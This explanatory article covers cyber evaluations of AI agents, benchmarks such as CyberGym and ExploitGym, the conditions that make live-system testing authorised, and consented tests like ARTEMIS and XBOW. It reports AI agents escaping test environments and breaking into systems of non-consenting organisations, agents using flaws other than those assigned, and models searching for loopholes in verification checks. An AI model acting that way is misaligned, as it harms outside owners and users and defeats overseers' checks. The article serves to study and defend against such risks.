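# Security testing of AI agents against live production systems: authorisation, intrusion and containment

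## Cyber evaluations, their targets and their test environments

A cyber evaluation measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems. The model is usually tested as an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run cyber evaluations before they release a model, often with an outside company (an evaluation partner) that builds or runs the tests. Governments also run them, including the United Kingdom through its AI Security Institute (AISI).

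The usual target of a cyber evaluation is a simulation, or a copy of a system that nobody depends on. A live system, or production system, is in real use, so an attack can harm its owner, users or data. In 2026, agents in several evaluations reached live systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part. In each known case, the agents went beyond the limits that the organisers had intended for the test. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations over an internet connection that neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew was open. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

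Authorisation is permission to access a system, given by someone entitled to grant it. Its scope is the set of systems, methods and times that the permission covers. Access without authorisation, or beyond its scope, is an intrusion, whatever the purpose. An agent that breaks into a real company's systems is intruding even if it mistakes them for part of a puzzle.

Cyber evaluations differ from security tests of AI products, in which the AI is the thing under attack. The US Department of Energy has a platform for each. On its Mjölnir testbed, users attack an AI model to measure how readily it leaks data or yields to manipulation. On its Stormbreaker platform, they measure how well a model can support defenders or help carry out an attack. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government institutes ran both kinds of test. One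 strand checked whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, sometimes because of an instruction that the testers had planted in a file. The other measured cyber skills. All the tools in the fraud and leakage strand were simulated, which made the tests less realistic but prevented unexpected effects on the outside world. Cyber evaluations can rely less on simulation, since the agent needs working tools and a system to break into.

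### Flags, benchmarks and ranges

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, long used to train human security specialists. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, and the player must break into the target and retrieve it. Anthropic gives its models a fictional scenario, tells them that the flag is on another machine in the network, and prescribes no method. Scoring is easy because the agent either retrieves the flag or does not. The company began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges.

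Capture-the-flag puzzles tend to be tidier than real software, so researchers turned to real flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 of them from 188 widely used software projects. The agent receives a program's code from before the flaw was repaired, along with a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and does not crash the repaired one. All this happens in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and keep it apart from the rest of the machine.

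The best agents of 2025 scored about 20% on CyberGym, a figure that is now out of date. Some of the agents' inputs also triggered flaws they had not been asked to find. Including those found in a wider search with the same agents, the team counted 34 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reported them to the maintainers. A test on copies is therefore not wholly separate from live systems, because a new flaw in the current version of a program is present in every live system that runs it.

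An agent that can trigger a flaw must do more to turn it into an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this further step with 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. In each task, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must develop it into an attack that runs code without permission. To prove that it has succeeded, the agent must obtain a flag that only such an attack can reach. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the given flaw and no other.

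With two hours per task and the usual software defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers turned standard defences on and reran the solved tasks, the models still succeeded on 45 and 21 respectively. More important for the safety of tests, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in all and GPT-5.5 captured 210, so 69 and 90 of their captures came through a flaw other than the one assigned. Sometimes the agent judged the assigned flaw useless and searched for a new one. The researchers rightly regard this as a sign of capability, but it also makes it risky to plan a test on the assumption that the agent will take the expected route.

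*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, covers more of the process. It tests agents on finding, demonstrating and repairing flaws, using 920 real vulnerabilities.

These benchmarks mostly deal with one program at a time, whereas an intruder in a company has to move through many machines. To test this, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, helped review the design. The agent has to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems, and the builders did not deliberately add a way in.

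AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal of AISI's cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

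The range had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, so the result does not show that the models could do the same to a well-run company. A configuration error also left an unintended path that let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had planned, even though AISI had spent five months on the range and outside experts had reviewed its design. Because the range had no internet connection, the error only made the evaluation somewhat less accurate.

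### Why developers and governments measure attack skills

Anthropic says it runs cyber evaluations because a developer has to decide before release which requests to block and who may use the model, and can hardly do so without knowing what the model can do. OpenAI sorts its models into risk levels under its Preparedness Framework. In December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the company said it was preparing extra safeguards for models that might reach the "High" level, at which a model could help with complex intrusions. Its models' capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had placed both Astra models at "Critical" by December 2026.

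Government tests also inform people who will never use the model. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also warned them against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Such measurements quickly become outdated. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months and then, with models available by February, in under five months.

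According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's security analysts reported in November that criminals and suspected state spies were using AI agents in live intrusions. They also reported that at least one operator had a system that turned newly published patches into working attacks with no human involved. These findings are a strong reason to measure what models can do, but they do not by themselves justify doing so on somebody's live system.

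### Testing with the classifiers off

A cyber classifier is a filter that detects and blocks dangerous cyber requests or actions. Public versions of the leading models run behind such filters, but testers commonly switch them off because results obtained with the filters on can badly understate a model's ability. *ExploitGym* reran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, and the model, which had previously solved 120 tasks, solved none. In 88.2% of cases the filter stopped the agent before it had used a single tool, and in the rest the agent never got past looking around.

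The unfiltered figure matters because some users can work without the filter. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that lift it for approved security researchers. A filter may also fail. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Haigh expects abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027 in open-weight models, which people can download and run without a filter.

A model can still refuse tasks when its classifiers are off, because safety training taught it to refuse. In the *ExploitGym* tests, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds with its filters off. The models in Anthropic's three incidents had also kept their safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did, and that testing without them is safe only with proper containment. Containment means keeping a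 test's effects within its scope through isolation, monitoring and the means to stop the test.

### Five kinds of test, by exposure

Zero Energy has no defenders or users, and in general, the safer a simulation is, the less it resembles the places where attacks happen. Testers therefore have reasons to accept some contact with live systems. Tests fall into five kinds according to how much contact the plan allows.

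In a sealed range, the agent can reach and damage only machines that the tester controls and whose owner has agreed to the test. Zero Energy ran this way. Outsiders are at risk only if the seal breaks, as it did at OpenAI, or was never complete, as in Anthropic's case. Their safety depends on how the network is actually connected, even if the tester believes it is closed or tells the agent so in the prompt.

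A range with internet access for tools keeps the target simulated but lets the agent go online, for instance to download software. AISI used this setup in July 2026, reasoning that a human attacker would also have internet access. In its *Incident Report*, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI points out that no agent had escaped its sandbox, the environment that separates running code from other systems; the internet connection was provided deliberately. An agent with this access could harm anyone it can reach online, including volunteers who maintain free software projects and who, unlike the tester and the model's developer, have not agreed to the test.

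The next step is to combine a cyber range with a live target whose owner has consented. For example, a company might let an agent attack a replica of its network and one real web service. The test could harm the company, its customers and whoever hosts the service. The company has agreed to this within a stated scope, but its customers probably do not know about it. The agent has to follow separate rules for the replica and the live service during the same test, because an action that is harmless in the replica may destroy real records in the service.

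When an evaluation uses only a live target whose owner has consented, there is no replica, and the agent takes every action on a system in use. This is close to the penetration tests that companies have long bought from human specialists, and it needs the same rules of engagement, written terms that set the scope, the people to contact and the conditions for stopping. The owner has agreed to those terms, but the people whose data the system holds bear part of the risk, generally without having been asked.

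The last kind of test targets a live system whose owner has not agreed to it. The test can harm the owner, the users and anyone else who depends on the system, none of whom has consented. Any access is an intrusion. No tester in the known 2026 cases chose this kind of test, but agents in the first two kinds of test ended up carrying it out.

The order follows the test plan and may not match the order of danger. An agent that can reach only one consenting company puts fewer non-consenting people at risk than an agent in a simulated network with unrestricted internet access.

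## What makes a test of a live system authorised

A test of a live system is authorised only if it meets five conditions: someone entitled to consent to testing of the system has done so, the permission names the system, it covers the tester's methods, it covers the time of the test, and the tester stops when the agreed stopping conditions arise. National laws define unauthorised access in their own terms, but professional security testing relies on these conditions.

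An act is an intrusion if any condition of authorisation fails, even in the middle of an agreed test. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to look for flaws in its appointments website for one week. If a receptionist signed the contract, the whole test is an intrusion, because nobody entitled to consent has done so. The other failures make only part of the work an intrusion. The testers intrude if they move from the website to the server that holds patient records, which the contract does not name. They also intrude if they flood the website with traffic, because their permission to look for flaws does not cover knocking the site offline. Leaving a program running into the eighth day is also an intrusion, as is any testing after the hospital phones to stop it.

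A developer can tell an agent in its prompt that it may attack whatever it finds, but the developer cannot consent to attacks on systems that belong to other people.

### How human testers obtain permission

The paperwork for a penetration test carried out by people covers each of the conditions. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115, sets out this paperwork. The guide is still in use. It is listed in *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a template for penetration-testing contracts issued in May 2025 by the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency.

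Every test should have a written plan, and a penetration test usually has rules of engagement as well, because the testers will do things that the organisation's policies forbid. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the rules. Their signatures cover only what the organisation controls. If some of its systems sit on another company's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent in writing too, and the same goes for a machine that several organisations share. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to check for themselves, before they begin, that every public internet address on the target list belongs to the client, because a single wrong digit could direct the attack at someone else's system.

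The plan lists the systems that testers may attack and those they may not, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot do without, even for an afternoon. It describes the permitted methods in detail and states the forbidden ones in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". Some firms also limit the pace of testing. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security company Praetorian, limits the company's testers to one password guess per account per hour on certain accounts and to low-volume scanning of the network. Such limits matter more for an AI agent, which can send requests far faster than a person can type.

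The plan also sets the hours of work, often in the evening when fewer people depend on the system. It lists people to call, and it gives the addresses of the testers' own machines so that the client's staff can tell the test from a real attack. The rules of engagement set out when to halt. If testers accidentally damage something or find a real intruder already inside, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that they stop work, at least on the affected systems, until the organisation has dealt with the incident and allowed them to resume. The plan should specify who can give that permission.

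Testers who want to depart from the plan need permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it. If they become unsure of the scope during the test, they are supposed to talk to the client's contact before continuing. An AI agent can do this only if the organisers have given it a way to pause and ask, and someone is available to answer.

Even an authorised penetration test is risky, because it uses real attacks on real systems and data. Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing a copy of the system when a technique is likely to take the original down or expose personal information. They concede that copies usually differ from the original, so testing one can miss flaws.

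### Disclosure policies and bug bounties as standing consent

A company that hires penetration testers knows who will test its systems. With a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation instead publishes the terms on which anyone may look for flaws in its systems and report them. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. Both give standing consent to test, but only to those who keep to the terms.

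Bug bounty terms cover the same matters as a penetration tester's paperwork. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* limits testing to sites that are in scope and that researchers know GitHub operates. Other companies run some of the sites under GitHub's web address, and those are off limits. GitHub treats research that follows its policy as authorised under US computer-misuse law, which is an example of a legal safe harbour. On Bugcrowd, one of the large bounty platforms, the *Standard Disclosure Terms* put every system outside a programme's target list out of scope. Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* requires researchers who come across any user data to stop testing and report at once.

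The time window is the least definite part. A standing policy has no fixed end, but its owner can withdraw it. GitHub reserves the right to end its programme at any time, and programmes often suspend reporting. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes on HackerOne, another large platform, and found that 135 had paused submissions. A researcher therefore has to read the policy on the day of the test, because an agent working from last month's copy may no longer have permission.

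Under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), a researcher formally accepts a customer's policy by submitting a report, which happens after the testing. Because the permission has to cover the testing itself, HackerOne also tells its members to read the policy before they start. HackerOne introduces the customer and the researcher, but it is not a party to any resulting contract between them and cannot by itself authorise an attack on the customer's system.

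### What the bounty platforms require of AI agents

HackerOne calls AI agents that search for flaws "hackbots". When it first admitted them, its co-founder Prins wrote in *Welcome, Hackbots* that they must not operate fully autonomously "yet". HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* no longer includes the word "yet", but it still bans fully autonomous operation. Human experts must investigate, validate and confirm every potential flaw before anyone submits it, and whoever operates an agent is responsible for what it does. Bugcrowd likewise requires researchers to manually review and validate any report they produced with generative AI.

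Both duties of review apply to the report. Neither platform requires a person to approve each action that an agent takes on a live system, and HackerOne does not specify how closely the operator must watch the agent as it works. An agent could access an unlisted server overnight and its operator could check the findings the next morning. The review would improve the report but come too late to prevent the intrusion. The operator would still have broken HackerOne's rules, which forbid AI-assisted testing that leads to out-of-scope activity or unsafe testing.

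HackerOne's penalties suggest that it was more worried about floods of unverified reports than about unsafe testing. A first offence of unsafe testing normally brings an educational notice, and a permanent ban comes only with the sixth. For submitting masses of unverified reports, including by misusing AI, the first offence brings a final warning and the third a permanent ban. HackerOne describes these as minimum penalties and can go further in a serious case. It is strict about reports because their volume has risen sharply. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), the AI-driven increase began in February 2026, and HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier. The company now verifies the identity of anyone who wants to submit to a bounty programme, though disclosure programmes remain open to all.

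Individual programmes can be stricter than the platform. pwnkit, which makes an AI testing tool, searched the policies of 590 programmes for keywords and found that 131 banned automation, 198 discouraged it or urged caution, 259 did not mention it and 2 expressly allowed it. A keyword search is a crude way to read a policy, and many of the bans may have been aimed at older scanning programs. Still, the count makes it unsafe to assume that a bounty programme welcomes agents. Where a policy does not mention automation, the platform's general rules apply. HackerOne encourages the responsible use of AI in finding flaws, so an agent under human direction is probably acceptable, while a fully autonomous one is not.

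AI developers might use bounty programmes as a supply of live targets. Bugcrowd reports that some security firms appear to have similarly exploited its platform by submitting thin reports from several accounts and using the verdicts to train their AI systems, which Bugcrowd says violates its terms. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May, require a company to identify itself, name an account owner whose identity HackerOne verifies, and take responsibility for all activity on the account. The company may not use material from the platform to train or improve AI models unless HackerOne or the programme expressly allows it.

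The same terms bar a commercial member from entering confidential information from the platform, including details of flaws, into a third party's AI tool without express permission. Many agents run on another company's model and send it whatever they find, so a member using one needs this permission as well as permission to test the system.

### Live tests that the law requires

Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, although a firm's supervisory authority can change the interval. The testers imitate the methods of attackers who pose a real threat to the firm. They test the live production systems that support several or all of its critical or important functions, such as payments.

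The duty falls only on selected firms, which the regulator notifies in good time, according to *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The firm proposes which functions and systems to test. The authority must validate that scope, which includes outsourced systems, according to *DORA DORA-Art.26*, a compliance summary from The Art of Service. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, according to the explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*, and the firm's defenders do not know that it is under way. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the results together, and the authority formally attests that the test took place.

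Article 26 also requires the firm to control the risk to its data, assets and critical functions during the test. Article 27 requires testers to be highly reputable, have proven expertise, hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. Banks that supervisors class as significant must use external testers, as FMA notes.

Much of this comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms that the European Central Bank maintains. The European Commission drafted the detailed rules for DORA tests, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, in accordance with TIBER-EU and kept its method, process and structure. TIBER-EU itself is guidance, as Legiscope, a compliance publisher, points out, and the binding duties are in DORA and the delegated regulation. A TIBER-EU test starts with research into the threats to the financial sector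 in general and then to the particular firm. The testers attack only after this research, so they know which methods to imitate before they touch a live system.

A legal requirement to undergo testing does not remove the need for permission. A bank that must be tested under DORA still engages the testers and agrees the terms with them. A stranger who attacked the bank could not justify the attack by citing that requirement, and neither could an AI developer. DORA exists to improve the defences of financial firms, and it gives no one a right to measure an agent's skill on them.

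### One scope sheet and six hard cases

The conditions are easy to state and harder to apply, and an invented example shows where the difficulties lie. An AI developer, here called the lab, tests an agent on two targets. One is a simulated network belonging to Velmora, a fictional company. The other is the live booking site of Ostrel Parcels, a courier firm that has agreed to take part. They draw up this scope sheet:

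| Condition | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Consent | Ostrel's head of security and the leader of the lab's test team sign for the whole test. Ostrel's hosting company signs for the test of the booking site. |
| Systems | The simulated Velmora network, on 20 listed machines at the lab, and Ostrel's booking site, at two listed internet addresses. Ostrel's payroll and payment systems are excluded. |
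| Methods | Finding flaws and demonstrating them with test accounts that Ostrel supplies. No other accounts, no changes to customer records, no deception of staff. |
| Time | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on five listed nights. |
| Stopping | Stop if the agent meets customer data, if the site slows down, if there are signs of a real intruder, or if Ostrel's duty contact asks. Only Ostrel's head of security can allow a restart. |

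Velmora is fictional, but a real business happens to trade under that name and has a website. If the agent attacks that website, the test fails the named-system condition, because the sheet lists particular machines and the website is not among them, despite the shared name. Adding the website's address to the sheet would not authorise the attack, because neither the lab nor Ostrel can consent on behalf of the real Velmora.

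While looking for information about Ostrel, the agent finds an employee's password on a public website. It may report the password but may not log in with it, because the permitted methods include only the test accounts. The employee's mistake did not give anyone permission to use the password. HackerOne also counts the use of production passwords that a programme has not approved as unsafe testing. A broader sheet could allow the agent to try found passwords on the booking site, but not on the employee's private email account, because Ostrel has no right to authorise access to it.

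Ostrel's booking site shares a rented cloud machine with other companies' sites. The agent may attack the booking site because the hosting company signed for a test of it. If the host had refused, the test of the live site could not have gone ahead, even if Ostrel wanted it. The signatures do not cover the other companies' sites, so if a flaw in the booking site opens a way into the rest of the machine, the agent must stop at the edge of Ostrel's part.

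A public package registry is a service from which programmers download ready-made software. If the lab has given the agent internet access, downloading a package is ordinary use of the registry. Uploading a harmful package in the hope that Ostrel's server will install it is an intrusion, even if the agent intends to reach only Ostrel. Neither the registry nor the computers of other people who might install the package are named systems.

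Ostrel's consent covers its booking site and does not depend on telling every employee, so the test is still authorised even though nobody told the night clerk. Unannounced tests are common, and tests under DORA are deliberately kept secret. The sheet's limits on method forbid deceiving staff, so an email that tricks the clerk into revealing a password would be an intrusion. If the clerk raises the alarm and the duty contact asks for a halt, the condition for stopping applies, and the agent has no permission for its next request, even if it is one step from success.

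In the last case, the agent finds a way from the simulated network into the lab's own office network. Entering it is an intrusion even though the lab owns both networks, because the office network is not a named system and the leader of a test team is not necessarily entitled to offer it as a target. The lab could have authorised the entry by listing the office network and having whoever is responsible for it sign. Even then, the permission would not cover other people's accounts and data on the network, or connected systems that the lab does not own.

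## AI agents tested on live systems with the owner's consent

The most fully documented test of AI agents on a live system with the owner's consent took place in 2025 on the computer science network of a large research university. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how several agents and ten professional penetration testers looked for flaws in the same 12 subnets, or sections of the network, which held about 8,000 machines. Seven subnets were open to the internet, and the other five could be reached only through the university's private connection.

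### ARTEMIS on a university network

The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS for the test. One language model acts as supervisor, creating other agents as needed and assigning them tasks. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS also periodically summarises its progress and restarts from the summary, so it can work for much longer than most agents. It ran for 16 hours, whereas OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's run, because the professionals had about ten hours each.

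They ran one version of ARTEMIS on GPT-5 alone and another on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Participants earned points for the severity of the flaws they found and for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting them. These are some of the results:

| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-placed professional | 13 of 13 submitted | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
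| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-placed professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This result does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it also ranks second on severity alone and third on either technical difficulty or the number of valid findings. The winner had the advantage of having studied the network from outside before the test began.

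The scoring formula deducted points from participants who confirmed a flaw but did not exploit it. This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but on a live system it rewards people and agents for going further than necessary to show that a flaw exists.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of running ARTEMIS on GPT-5 alone at $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but five of that version's eleven findings were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model usage fees, not the cost of the people who supervised the agent.

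ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom made none. For example, it claimed to have logged in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same software and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its page. When given hints about four flaws it had missed, ARTEMIS found each of them at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one.

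The university consented through its vulnerability disclosure policy and through its IT department, which worked with the researchers throughout. The rules limited testing to the listed subnets, excluding the rest of the university's systems and outside cloud providers. They also banned deceiving staff and anything likely to cause an outage, lock accounts or destroy data.

To enforce these limits, a computer science student trained by the IT department watched each agent session live. The student could end a session by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or disconnecting the machine from the network. A member of the IT department monitored the network's logs at the same time. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the scope or do anything unsafe.

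That is encouraging, but the main comparison included only two long ARTEMIS runs. In AISI's tests with internet access, the risk of an agent acting against outsiders was about 8% per run. If ARTEMIS had the same risk, there would still be a more than 80% chance that neither run would show such behaviour. The set-ups differed, so the true risk for ARTEMIS could be higher or lower.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on a model's refusals to keep a test within bounds. Anthropic's Claude Code and a research agent called MAPTA refused the task, but ARTEMIS, which used the same models, never did. Whether a model refuses to attack can evidently depend on the software around it and how that software words the task.

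Testing the agents only on puzzles would have missed some of these differences. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent, a simpler agent using the same model, solved 45.9%, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent. This result supports the argument by Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, that capture-the-flag benchmarks lack the depth and complexity of real networks.

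Another research agent, Incalmo, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated laboratory environments, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. On the university network, however, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing because its sequence of tasks was too rigid. The two tests may have used different models and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it would be unwise to choose an agent for real work based on the laboratory result alone.

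### XBOW on HackerOne

In 2025 XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, tried its agent on many live systems by entering it in public and private programmes on HackerOne, relying on their standing consent. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the agent submitted nearly 1,060 flaws and reached first place in the platform's US ranking. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), a post on the company's site, reports that by August the agent had topped the global ranking for the second quarter.

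When XBOW published its figures, organisations had fixed 130 of the reported flaws and accepted another 303 as valid, together about 41% of the submissions. Another 208 were duplicates of earlier reports, 209 were "informative", meaning they required no action, and 36 were not applicable. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. The 41% probably understates XBOW's accuracy, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. XBOW also claims in the same post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. New York University's notice *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a much lower total of 285 vulnerabilities and does not explain the difference.

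XBOW checked each finding automatically before a person saw it. For a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser, a program opened the page and checked whether the script ran. Other checks used a language model. Dolan-Gavitt, the New York University professor who led the work, explains in his talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) that stricter checks accept fewer false findings but reject more real flaws. He also warns that models search for loopholes in the checks, since exploiting one is easier than finding a new flaw. Having a separate program reproduce the effect is therefore safer than letting the agent judge its own success.

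XBOW's security team reviewed the agent's findings before submission, as HackerOne's policy required, but by then the agent had already acted on the live system. XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract the permitted targets and methods from each programme's policy. It made at least one mistake, and a programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. Any testing the agent had done there was an intrusion because it used a forbidden method, even though the programme welcomed human researchers.

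XBOW also expanded the listed web addresses to find related sites, which is risky because other companies may run some of them. XBOW reports no intrusion into another company's site.

XBOW's ranking shows that an automated system, with people helping to choose targets and review reports, could find many flaws that organisations accepted as worth reporting. It does not show that the agent was a better tester than any particular person, because XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once and rank possible targets by how promising they looked. Its figures also omit the number of sites it attacked without success. The ARTEMIS study makes a fairer comparison because all participants worked on the same network for a similar time.

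Live programmes gave XBOW a variety of targets that would be hard to reproduce on a range, from new software to systems about 30 years old. The company says the agent found a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks that affected more than 2,000 machines. Waisman calls HackerOne the company's "live-fire range" and says XBOW released each new capability there. XBOW also collected records of the agent's work to improve its models. A company might now need express permission to do this under HackerOne's terms.

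### Consented tests in 2026

No published test from 2026 appears to match the ARTEMIS study in both scale and detail. Companies have reported impressive results, but several either did not involve an attack on a live system or lacked the details needed to judge them.

HackerOne spent 30 days in July 2026 examining its own code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In *Project Glasswing*, Aggarwal, the company's chief product officer, describes this as applying the model to HackerOne's production environment, but the model analysed the code in a sandboxed system. Consent was straightforward because HackerOne owned the code, and the sandbox kept the work away from users. On its first run, the model found a critical flaw that could have let an attacker run programs on HackerOne's machines. HackerOne's configuration prevented anyone from exploiting the flaw, although a later change could have removed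 that protection. Code analysis can find such a flaw safely, but an attack on the live system would have shown more directly that the flaw posed no immediate danger.

Anthropic says that Oracle is using Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in Oracle's products and cloud several times faster than before. This claim about repairs does not establish how well an agent can attack a defended live system.

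The security company Hacktron AI sells continuous testing in which its agents attack a client's systems under agreed rules of engagement. Researchers monitor the agents, and the company stops and contacts the client if a test might interrupt a service. Hacktron AI's *Continuous Red Teaming Against the Whole Attack Surface* also claims that one flaw in image-processing software opened paths into OpenAI, Slack, Meta and other companies for under $3,000 in model fees. It does not say what testing, if any, each company had agreed to, or how many attempts failed. The claim is advertising, and without those details the work cannot be counted as a consented test.

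False findings remained common in 2026. PentesterLab (2026) describes a team whose bug-hunting agent produced about 80% false positives at first. A second agent, which tried to disprove the findings, reduced this to about 60%. *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* reports a survey of 158 security practitioners. Of those who used AI to produce findings, 87.8% said the results needed significant manual checking. The company behind the survey sells AI penetration tests, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

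Researchers also considered what a test should record besides the number of flaws. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that a client cannot learn from a capability score whether the agent stayed in scope, whether its findings are true or whether anyone can audit its actions. *Agentic Security* (2026), by the builders of the penetration-testing agent Inspectra, argues that software outside the model must enforce the scope. A limit written only in the prompt can fail when the agent reads text designed to make it ignore the limit. This is a particular danger on live systems, where strangers may have written what the agent reads.

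Markovic reports on a review of 111 studies that reaches similar conclusions about passwords and damage. Before an agent tries a password it has found, its operator should have a record of where the password came from, who owns it and which system the agent may try it on. The reviewers also want testing systems to reverse every change an agent makes and to measure how completely they did so. A leftover account or altered setting does no harm in a range, where the tester can delete everything and start again, but on a live system it could give a later attacker a way in.

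### Developers that test their own systems

AI developers can also consent to attacks on their own systems. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was developing tools that use its models to regularly test its research environments for security weaknesses in software, supporting services and configuration. It had begun with its existing security teams and intended to move towards "more autonomous and continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents act as attackers.

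OpenAI published this plan in August 2026, without results. The plan describes controls that could also limit the effects of such tests, including two separate layers of network isolation and a tool, still in development, for shutting down evaluations quickly. It does not specify which limits apply to the attacking agents themselves or whether a person approves their actions.

Testing the real research environment can reveal a forgotten connection or misconfigured service that would let an agent out, before an agent in an ordinary evaluation finds it. A copy of the environment might not have the same flaw. But an agent that breaks through a barrier may then be able to reach other people's systems, and OpenAI can authorise attacks on the barrier but not on those systems. A sound test would therefore need a second barrier that the agent has no permission to attack.

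OpenAI's monitoring staff would also need to distinguish the permitted attack from a real one. If agents run continuously, staff could get used to suspicious activity and assume that a new alarm comes from the test. Separate identities for the testing agents, and an up-to-date list of what each may attack, would reduce this risk.

### How far the results generalise

The ARTEMIS results come from one university network of mostly Unix machines and a few running Windows. A bank or factory would have different weaknesses, and a mistake there would do more harm. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten professionals and a few agent runs were too few for reliable statistical comparisons, and that ten hours is much shorter than the usual one or two weeks for a penetration test. The models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how many flaws the agents of late 2026 would find.

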